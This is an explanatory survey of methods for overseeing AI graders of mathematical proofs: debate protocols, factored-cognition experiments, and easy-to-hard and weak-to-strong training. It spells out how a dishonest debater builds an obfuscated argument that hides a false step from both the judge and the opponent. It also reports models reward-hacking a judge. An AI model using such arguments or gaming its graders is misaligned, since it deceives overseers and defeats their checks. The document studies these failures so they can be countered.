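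A long proof may also draw on more fields than any one referee knows. This was true even of problem 5, whose human proof fits in eight pages. Jonathan Mattingly, one of its three contributors, said it took the right mix of people, some who had the idea for the main argument and others who knew how to prove the estimates it needed. With a much longer proof, each referee might be able to judge only some parts and would have to rely on colleagues for the rest.

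## Splitting arguments into sub-claims: debate experiments and the prover-estimator protocol

Someone who cannot judge a conclusion may still be able to judge the smaller claims behind it. Referees rely on this when they divide a long proof among themselves. The judge has to check whether each sub-claim is true and whether the sub-claims together imply the conclusion, and can split any sub-claim that is still too hard. Researchers call this factored cognition, especially when each piece goes to a person who sees nothing else. A formal proof is the extreme case, with steps so small that a program can check them.

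An argument can have too many steps for a judge to check them all. Suppose it has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error, and would need to check 950 steps for a 95% chance. An opponent who knows where the error is can save the judge nearly all of this work. The opponent asks what the argument has established by step 500, then says which half contains the error. They split that half in the same way and continue until a single step remains, which takes ten halvings because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The judge then checks only that step.

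Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI models this way in 2018 and called the method debate. Two models argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement step by step, and a person decides who is right about the last point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example from software in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model reviews it and claims that one function returns a wrong value. The writer traces through the function to defend it, the reviewer disputes a call to a shared library, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer then replies that the program runs on a different version of the library, which a person can check without understanding the program.

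Such a debate produces a verdict on the whole argument but a label for only one step. It can still improve the other steps, because the writer does not know which step the opponent will attack.

### Film reviews, judged one step at a time

Ought, a research non-profit, tested factored cognition with people using two web apps (Ought, 2018). In Mosaic, participants answered questions by splitting them into further questions, while Relay let them divide the work in other ways.

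Ought (2020) reported a later experiment that used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of sub-claims, each backed by short quotes from the review, and a second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Participants who had not read the review each saw one step. Some saw a sub-claim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was. Others saw the main claim and its sub-claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. An argument passed only if every step passed.

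Participants who saw only the main claim were guessing, and got 20 of 51 right. With the full arguments, the method judged 69% of 49 claims correctly. It accepted 11 arguments, 10 of them for true claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 arguments for true claims. Rejecting every argument would have given 51% accuracy. Ought chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the results, and with other cut-offs the accuracy fell as low as 55%. Using quotes alone, with no sub-claims between them and the main claim, gave 65% accuracy, and Ought could not tell whether the four-point difference was real.

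The participants often disagreed widely about the same step, though the arguments averaged only about four steps each. Some errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotes supporting this claim, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant immature adults. Several remarks scattered through the review made this clear, but none fitted into a short quote that the second expert could use in reply.

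Other errors came from the link between the sub-claims and the conclusion. The conclusion of one argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Its sub-claims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both can be true while the conclusion is false, and the reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The participants did not notice that the conclusion didn't follow. Of the nine false claims that passed at one typical cut-off, eight involved missing evidence of this kind.

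### Errors that neither debater can find

Ought's participants could be guided to the weak step only through quotes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments that did include an active opponent. People played both debaters and argued about physics problems. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were careful readers who could not have judged the answers alone.

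The researchers first fixed several ways of cheating. For example, dishonest debaters used words vaguely and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. The new rules let an opponent question a teammate of the debater who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement, and use any inconsistency as evidence. But they found no fix for one tactic, the obfuscated argument. This is a wrong argument made of many plausible sub-claims, in which neither the judge nor an honest opponent can locate the error.

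Such arguments are easy to build. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that seems about 50% likely to be true, and makes two sub-claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together they imply *F*, which is false, so at least one of them is wrong. The error is in sub-claim 1 if *A* is false and in sub-claim 2 if *A* is true, so an opponent who does not know whether *A* is true cannot say which sub-claim is wrong. The debater can then split each sub-claim in the same way, using a new statement that is 50% likely to be true. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 small claims, one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

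This removes the opponent's advantage in the 1,000-step example. To find the false step in ten halvings, the opponent must choose the correct half ten times in a row. An opponent who has to guess succeeds with probability (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, which is no better than checking one step at random. The opponent may therefore lose even when it knows for certain that *F* is false, perhaps from a separate proof.

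Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number. Known tests quickly show that it is not prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*, and is therefore prime. The opponent knows that one of these two claims is false, but could not reliably say which without being able to factor the number. A judge might see through this case, because searching for factors looks much harder than proving that a primality test works. The physics arguments had no such sign. In one about an iceberg and another about a train on a circular track, Barnes and Christiano could find the flaw only by reading every claim.

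Honest arguments in physics were also long. Two examples had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater. In both kinds of debate, one side says the argument is probably sound, and the other says it probably has an error somewhere. Dishonest debaters win if judges accept every argument in which the opponent cannot point to an error, but honest debaters lose if judges reject long arguments.

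Barnes and Christiano give no figures for how often judges reached the wrong verdict, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The experiments therefore show that people can build such arguments, but not how often they would arise in debates between trained models. The researchers concluded that judges should trust an argument only if random checking would probably expose any flaw in it. Such an argument must be short, or robust enough that its conclusion fails only if many sub-claims do.

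### Premise links help model graders

Splitting also helps with the simpler problem of a grader overlooking a visible error because there is too much else to read. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had language models link each step of a solution to its premises, the earlier steps it depends on. The premises must be enough to verify the step, and each one must be necessary.

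A grader then checks each step's calculation by itself, and its logic using only the step's premises. Finally, software follows the links and marks any step that is sound in itself but has a false premise as an "accumulation error". The grader therefore has to catch only the original error, whereas Hard2Verify's annotators had to track such dependencies themselves.

With premise links, graders were 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate at identifying errors than when they saw the whole solution up to the step being graded. The gain depends on finding the right premises. On competition problems from MATH, Llama 3.1 70B found 97% of them and GPT-4o 90%, but Qwen 2.5 7B found only 60%. About 30% of the premises the two better models listed were wrong. An unnecessary premise only adds clutter, but a missing one can make a sound step look unsupported.

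A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the solutions to school and competition problems. Trained people can judge the steps in such solutions, so the result shows that splitting makes a grader more accurate on these steps, but not that it helps to grade steps people can't judge.

Step-by-step checking can make a grader less accurate on harder proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared model graders with human experts on Olympiad-level proofs. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking led the models to reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. The researchers suspect that the models missed how a proof's overall structure resolves an apparent gap in one place. The prompt was also stricter than the others, which may explain some of the drop.

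Dividing the work by type of check was more successful. Naik and colleagues had a model read each proof 12 times, five times with a general prompt and seven times with specialised ones, such as one for checking how the proof used known theorems. They accepted a proof if the model accepted it in at least eight readings. This raised the balanced accuracy of small open models by up to 9.1 points. Every reading covered the whole proof, so the model never had to judge a step out of context.

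### Doubly-efficient debate: write everything out

One way to prevent obfuscated arguments is to make the debater write down every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a debate that works roughly like this:

1. One model answers a question and writes out its complete reasoning, in steps that a person could judge.
2. A second model reads the reasoning and points to a step that it believes a person would reject.
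3. A person judges the disputed step, and the verdict decides the debate.

In the 1,000-step example, the opponent can go through every step and predict what a person would decide about it, so it no longer has to guess which half contains the error.

The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. They also proved that the honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to produce the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The name refers to the limited work required of both the honest debater and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to human judgements that vary at random and checked the main theorem for that case in Lean, a proof assistant.

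They describe the method as process-based feedback, a type of training that includes step grading. Their example is a long legal contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. A lawyer would have to judge only a few sentences, as long as the opposing model could find the one with the error.

The requirement to write everything out is also the method's main limitation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that people can check may be far too long to write, even when the model's own version is short. For example, a model might answer a physics problem in a few steps using a concept it has learned, but need thousands of steps to justify the answer to someone without that concept.

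### Prover-estimator debate: put probabilities on the sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, tries to avoid writing out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob. Alice defends an answer, and Bob's only job is to say how likely her claims are to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
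2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She splits the question into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. This also fixes a probability for each sub-claim by itself.
4. A program draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out which answer it implies. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
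5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, which becomes the question for the next round. Bob's probability for it becomes the number that she can challenge.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise with each round. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate favours her answer.

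Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to find the false one. In the prover-estimator protocol, he can say that each sub-claim is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent with rejecting the conclusion, so Alice can't exploit them. She picks one sub-claim, which is probably true, and splits it into ten smaller ones to hide any error. Bob now gives each of these a 99% chance of being true, and after one more split, 99.9%. The debate could have ended at any of 1,000 claims, and a person will probably judge the one Alice chose to be true. If so, Bob's estimate was off by only 0.1 percentage points, and Alice gains almost nothing.

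In other words, Alice now has to find an error in Bob's probabilities. If neither of them can find anything wrong, Bob wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two main results about this game. First, an honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum average reward whatever Bob does, provided that she can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable, a condition explained below. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward for wrong answers close to zero. He needs somewhat more computation than she does, but he does not have to solve problems that she could not solve. Alice therefore does best by answering nearly all questions correctly.

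However, Bob's computation grows quickly with *q*, the number of sub-claims per split. The bound contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten sub-claims. The results also concern averages over many questions and do not guarantee a correct verdict on any particular one.

The definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

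### Why a hundred good premises may not be enough

An argument is stable if small doubts about its sub-claims cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of differing from its true value, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

If a conclusion needs 100 independent premises, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. One percentage point of doubt about each premise becomes 63 points of doubt about the conclusion. It can be worse if the premises are not independent. If exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, every premise is still 99% likely to be true, but the conclusion is certainly unsupported. In this worst case, ρ is 100.

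Suppose that Alice is honest and all 100 premises are true. Bob can still say that each is 99% likely and exactly one is false, as he would for an obfuscated argument. Alice can object only that each 99% should be 100%. That difference is as small as the one a dishonest Alice could exploit, so the protocol cannot distinguish the two cases and rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safer error. An honest Alice can still win if she finds a stable argument for the same conclusion.

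Arguments from many separate pieces of evidence are often stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so small doubts about each study hardly matter, and ρ is only about 4. A mathematical proof is usually far less stable, because one false step can invalidate it.

### A simpler protocol: sample the sub-claims

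*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice must defend it in the same way. At the end, a person judges the one remaining claim.

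Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He keeps the sum of all the weights, ρ, as small as possible, then picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false sub-claims have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. In the drug example, each of the 66 supporting studies gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the conclusion is wrong, Bob picks a false study with a probability of at least 17/66, or about 26%.

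If the argument has *d* levels of sub-claims, one run exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table applies this formula to four arguments with wrong conclusions.

| Argument | Claims at the lowest level | Minimum chance of exposing the error in one run | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, all necessary, split once | 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 1,024 steps, all necessary, split into halves ten times | 1,024 | 0.1% | about 3,100 |
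| 99 studies, 66 said to support the conclusion | 99 | 26% | 11 |
| The same split repeated at three levels | 970,299 | 1.7% | about 175 |

Sampling saves a great deal of work in the last row, but reading every step would take less work in the first two. Halving the argument does not help either, because ρ is 2 at each of the ten levels, which multiplies to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if human judgements are the only way to learn whether the small claims are true. For the 1,000-step argument, being right 95% of the time would take at least 900 judgements. The limit does not apply if an opponent can locate an error by some other means, such as recognising a bad calculation. It is not yet known whether a protocol could make use of such abilities.

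The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in other ways. Its guarantee holds for each question, not only on average. Honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas Bob's best strategy in prover-estimator debate depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Bob also doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false in the new protocol, only how the conclusion depends on them.

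All these theorems define the right answer on a small claim as the human verdict. If people systematically misjudge such claims, the protocols will reproduce their mistakes. The protocols therefore still depend on annotators judging the smallest claims correctly, and Ought's participants had trouble doing so even for claims about a one-page review.

### What happens with trained models

The proofs show how ideal players should behave in these games, but only experiments can show whether training produces such players. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe their experiments as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used long reasoning tasks with checkable answers and matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still report misaligned incentives.

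Simpler forms of debate have done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes an experiment on mathematics problems with known answers, with a language model as the judge. When the researchers trained a single model to please this judge, its scores kept rising while its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When they trained two models to debate each other, scores and accuracy rose together. The known answers let the researchers measure accuracy independently of the judge, but an outcome reward would also have worked on these problems.

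In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with one-sided advice on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Pairs above that level included Claude Opus 4.6 arguing before Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro arguing before Gemini 3 Flash. The judges were models here too, so neither experiment shows how well a person would judge an argument beyond their own ability.

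### Which tasks split well

Calculations split well, as do derivations that state their premises, because a person can check each line with little context and any error is in a specific line. One false line can still ruin the result, so people have to check every line or rely on an opponent to find the false one. In many calculations, a competent opponent can find it.

Source checks are also easy to split off, because anyone can look up a citation. But when a First Proof submission cited a Larry Guth paper for a theorem that wasn't in it, only a specialist could recognise that the theorem was essentially the whole problem, because that judgement depends on how the theorem relates to the rest of the field.

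Omissions are harder to handle because a proof that leaves out a case, as in Hard2Verify, may contain no false statement to dispute. Li and colleagues mention a similar problem in data research, where an AI agent calculates hundreds of statistics for different groups and then analyses the most surprising one. The conclusion could be misleading even if each calculation is correct. A debate could expose this if the opponent knew about the discarded statistics and made the count of them a disputed claim.

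Some judgements depend on a whole text. One film review in Ought's experiments described a woman's run of bad luck: a racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck belching smoke in traffic, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The full paragraph makes it clear that the reviewer likes the film, though the reviewer never says so directly. Participants who saw only short quotes could not tell this, and Ought hoped that larger arguments would help.

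Experts' intuitions may be the hardest to split into sub-claims. A physicist may rightly trust an approach because it resembles many that have worked before, yet be unable to give a judge a chain of sub-claims supporting it. Barnes and Christiano expect debate to work poorly for such knowledge. They suggest that people will instead need reasons to trust a model when it applies what it has learned from examples to new cases.

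## Graders trained on easy problems and applied to hard ones

People who cannot judge the steps of a hard proof can usually judge those of an easy one, and many errors look the same in both. Dividing both sides of an equation by *x* is invalid if *x* might be zero, whether the equation comes from a school exercise or a research paper. A model trained on enough easy steps marked correct or incorrect might learn what makes a step valid, then apply that standard to mathematics its annotators could not follow. Researchers call it easy-to-hard generalization when a model trained with labels on only easy problems performs well on hard ones.

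Labels on easy problems cannot supply all the knowledge a grader needs for hard ones. Labelled school exercises, however many, would not teach a grader the exact statement of the result that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro overstated in First Proof's problem 5. The grader has to know it already from pretraining, the general training on text that comes before any labels. Training on the labels then only has to get the grader to use what it knows to judge steps.

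Unlike training on easy problems, weak-to-strong training uses labels for the hard material itself. A less capable supervisor produces these labels and gets some wrong, and a more capable model trains on them, mistakes included. The best-known experiments on both methods date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than today's.

### Labels on levels 1 to 3 of MATH

The competition problems in the MATH dataset have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. They used solutions and step labels from PRM800K for the easy problems, but only the questions for the hard ones. They tested on 500 other problems. Judging by the published percentages, 262 of these were hard.

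The researchers trained three kinds of grader, all based on Llemma, an open mathematical model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. An outcome grader learned to predict whether the final answer was right, a process grader learned to predict the step labels, and a combined grader learned to predict both. To pick an answer, the researchers generated many solutions and weighted each solution's vote by its grader's score.

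In one level-5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel down a hallway. The hallway is 10 metres long, but in many of its solutions the model ignored the units, divided 90 by 2.5 and answered 36. A simple majority vote would have chosen 36, by 139 votes to 99. The combined grader's scores totalled 11.3 for the 139 wrong solutions and 23.7 for the 99 right ones, so the weighted vote chose 10.

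With 1,024 solutions per problem, weighted voting with the 34-billion-parameter models got 52.5% of all 500 problems right, compared with 46.0% for a simple majority vote among 256 solutions. The graders helped more on hard problems than on easy ones, although their training included no labels on hard problems. They were most useful in algebra and precalculus, and least useful in counting and probability. The combined grader did best, and the process grader was only slightly better than the outcome grader on hard problems.

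Sun and colleagues then used the process grader's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. They ran the experiment with PRM800K and again with Math-Shepherd, whose step labels come from a program that checks final answers. The table shows the share of test problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved on its first attempt.

| Training | PRM800K: easy | PRM800K: hard | Math-Shepherd: easy | Math-Shepherd: hard |
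|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating easy solutions only | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then rewards for right answers, easy problems only | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Then rewards for right answers, all problems | 42.0% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 13.4% |
| Then rewards from the step grader on all problems, and for right answers on easy ones | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the method, because the grader's scores worked better than the true answers to the hard problems. But the true answers were easy to beat, since adding them made the model worse at hard problems than training on easy problems alone. This was probably because the model solved so few hard problems that it seldom earned a reward.

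The gains on hard problems are also very small. With PRM800K, the model solved 32 of the 262 hard problems after imitation and 39 after training with the grader. But it solved 37 after training on easy problems with no step grader, so the grader added two at most. With Math-Shepherd, the grader also added two, from 40 to 42. Differences this small could be due to chance. With a different training algorithm, adding the hard problems reduced accuracy on them from 16.0% to 10.7%. The researchers also decided when to stop training by testing on problems from all five levels, so the answers to some hard problems influenced the result.

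Nearly all of these figures concern final answers. In a separate test on PRM800K steps, half of which were correct, the process grader labelled 80.4% of the steps correctly and the outcome grader 64.3%. The test mixed easy and hard problems, so it does not measure how accurately the graders labelled steps in level 4 and 5 problems.

A similar experiment with programming problems used no step labels. The researchers trained an outcome grader on introductory problems and used it to pick the best of 16 programs. Compared with taking the model's single most likely program, this raised the share of fully correct solutions from 6.0% to 10.7% on interview-level problems. On the 100 competition problems, the number of correct solutions rose from one to three.

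### What the easy examples contribute

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models to answer questions rather than to grade answers. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college physics and computer science. The researchers compared accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no training on the task:

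supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

The result was usually between 70% and 100%. In some experiments, the only training was ten example questions in the prompt. Ten school questions cannot teach college physics, so the model must have known the physics already. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data brings out this knowledge equally well at every level of difficulty. They also found that easy data can be better when hard data costs more or has more labelling errors.

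Training on easy data can recover a high percentage of the gap between no training and training on hard data, even when the improvement is small. If a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly with no training, 53% after training on easy data and 54% after training on hard data, the easy data has recovered 75% of the gap with a gain of three points. Hase and colleagues also warn that performance may begin to fall once the difference in difficulty between easy and hard data is large enough.

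That seems to have happened with chess. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) trained models from the GPT-4 family on chess puzzles from Lichess, which rates puzzles and players on the same kind of scale. After training on puzzles rated at most 1,200, for example, the models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. The models had seen games between strong players in pretraining, so they probably knew more about chess than they used after training on easy puzzles.

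### Weak-to-strong training

Most of the work by Burns and colleagues, who were at OpenAI, was about weak-to-strong training. They wanted to know how well people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models in place of people. The experiment had three parts:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels. This was the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and a large model trained on those labels. This was the student.
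3. They trained the same large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. This was the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The share of the performance gap recovered is 0% if the student does no better than its supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image-recognition model that classified 56.6% of photographs correctly. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. It gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or 42%.

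On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, the students usually recovered about 10% of it, and almost never more than 20%. The reward modelling result is more relevant to step graders because that task is the closest to grading, although a preference between two replies is much vaguer than a verdict on a proof step.

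Burns and colleagues improved recovery on language tasks by rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, typical recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modelling, extra training on unlabelled chatbot conversations added 10 to 20 points. Stopping the training at the best moment brought the total to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

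Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of supervisors, in which each model labelled data for a slightly larger one. This worked well in chess, helped only a little on language tasks and did not help with reward models. These mixed results are a reason to be careful with graders that produce their own training labels, as DeepSeekMath-V2's grader does after initial training on expert scores.

The performance gap recovered can also make the supervisor's labels look more useful than they are. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, so the student has recovered half of the gap. If the large model would have scored 69% without any labels, the labels added only one of a possible eleven points. For this reason, Hase and colleagues used the untrained model as their baseline. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no training.

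### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

A student model trained to reproduce its supervisor's labels may also reproduce the supervisor's systematic mistakes. For example, if annotators accept every step that begins "by symmetry" without checking the symmetry, a grader can learn to accept such steps too, and more labels from the same annotators will only reinforce the error. Random mistakes do little harm because they have no pattern to learn. In synthetic tests, Burns and colleagues found that students improved less on their supervisors when the supervisors' errors were easy to imitate.

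They also saw copying in their main experiments. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its true accuracy at reward modelling often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be copying at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

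Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues doubt that this will hold when the supervisors are human. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a capable model may easily predict what a person would say, errors included. The large models in the experiments had never been trained to predict what a smaller model would say.

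Training only on easy problems avoids most wrong labels, but easy problems can still teach a grader the wrong rule. For example, school solutions seldom depend on a cited research paper, so training on them does little to teach a grader to check citations. Correct steps may also share a style that is easier to learn to recognize than validity.

### Later tests

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and Logeswaran, 2025) reports the most encouraging recent result for step graders. Its grader, ThinkPRM, writes out its reasoning before it marks a step. ThinkPRM was trained on about 8,000 step labels, 1% of PRM800K, but on ProcessBench it outperformed graders trained on about a hundred times more data. It also did better at choosing answers to MATH problems and to problems from AIME 2024, a harder American competition.

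ThinkPRM's training appears to have carried over to harder material, since ProcessBench includes Olympiad problems. ThinkPRM needed so few labels that most of its skill probably came from its underlying reasoning model. Such transfer has limits, since older step graders failed on the Olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for conditions in which easy-to-hard methods fail. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on easy true-or-false comparisons of two numbers. They used it to judge harder statements, including solutions to GSM8K problems, and compared the probe with methods that use no labels.

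In one test, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while adding punctuation to a solution usually changed it by less than 5 points. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods, including the probe trained on easy comparisons, made predictions that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

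The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively right answer. A good grader would score these judgements near the middle of the scale, but all the methods scored them about as confidently as the mathematics. If a step grader had the same fault, its scores would not show when a proof was too hard for it to judge.

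One advantage of the probe trained on easy comparisons was that a shortage of malicious computer commands could not affect it, because it never trained on commands. It told malicious commands from safe ones fairly well with a 70-billion-parameter model, but did much worse with an eight-billion-parameter model. Canavan and colleagues did not test graders that write out their reasoning, as ThinkPRM does, so their results don't show that such graders have the same weaknesses.

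Some developers restrict when a step grader can influence training. *VeriGate* uses its step grader only when all of the model's attempted solutions to a problem fail the final check. Otherwise, the reward depends on the final check alone. This keeps the grader's errors out of training on problems the model sometimes solves. But *VeriGate* still uses it on the problems that are hardest for the model, where the grader's labels are probably least reliable.

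### Testing on problems with known answers

All the hard problems in these experiments had known answers, and trained people could have judged the steps in the MATH solutions. The models may also have met similar problems in pretraining. Burns and colleagues accept that this could make their results too optimistic, because a superhuman model might have abilities that no human text describes and that are harder to bring out. The image experiment is partial evidence against this concern, because its student had learned only from unlabelled images, yet it did better than AlexNet.

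The usual reply is that accuracy can be measured only on problems with known answers. Even *ScalePRM* (2025), which trains step graders without correct answers, tests them against ProcessBench's human labels. The reply is a fair defence of the experiments, but some test problems are better than others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used the task of telling which of two blog posts a man wrote, at which models are far better than people. The answers are known because the collection records each author's gender. But this task has no steps to grade, and people can check the answers without following the model's reasoning.

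The same work includes a task that was impossible by design. The model was told to choose the better of two poems, but not that the better poem was the one that mentioned the sun. Without labels, it did no better than guessing. Labels on easy steps likewise have to identify the right concept, and they can fit more than one.

Suppose one grader has learned to accept valid steps, and another has learned to accept steps that a careful annotator would find convincing. The two give the same labels on easy problems and on level-5 MATH problems, because a careful annotator can judge both. They differ only on steps that careful annotators misjudge, so a developer cannot tell from a high MATH score which grader they have trained.

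A better test would use annotators whose ability is known to be limited. High-school students could label school problems, a grader trained on their labels could mark university-level proofs, and specialists could check its marks. Burns and colleagues suggest something similar, with third-graders supervising a strong model. If the grader correctly rejected steps that the students found convincing, it would have learned more than its annotators' beliefs. The result would apply only to proofs that the specialists could judge.

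## DeepSeekMath-V2: a grader that starts from expert scores and then labels proofs itself

DeepSeekMath-V2, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes and grades competition proofs. Its grader first learned from experts' scores. DeepSeek then used the grader to label harder proofs and trained it again on those labels, repeating this until people no longer labelled any proofs. The grader scores each proof as a whole rather than marking every step, but it must list the faults that justify its score.

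### Expert scores, and a check for invented faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and experts scored a random sample of them on three levels:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
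- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

Shao and colleagues do not say how many proofs the experts scored, so outsiders cannot tell how much human judgement the later labels depend on.

The grading instructions also rule out full marks for any proof that cites a paper for a result without proving it. Under this rule, the First Proof submissions that cited a result in place of the hardest step would not have received full marks, and a grader can apply it without knowing the literature. The rule suits competitions, but almost every research paper would break it because research papers routinely cite results without proving them.

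The researchers trained the grader by reinforcement learning. If *s* is the expert's score and *s′* the grader's, the reward for the score is:

R_score = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|

A grader that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 therefore earns 0.5. But a grader that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if it has made up the faults. To prevent this, the researchers added meta-verification, a second check on whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. Experts rated a set of the grader's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second model learned to predict the ratings. Its rating, R_meta, then became part of the grader's reward:

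R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

(R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.)

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured that quality, so some of the improvement may only show that the grader had learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

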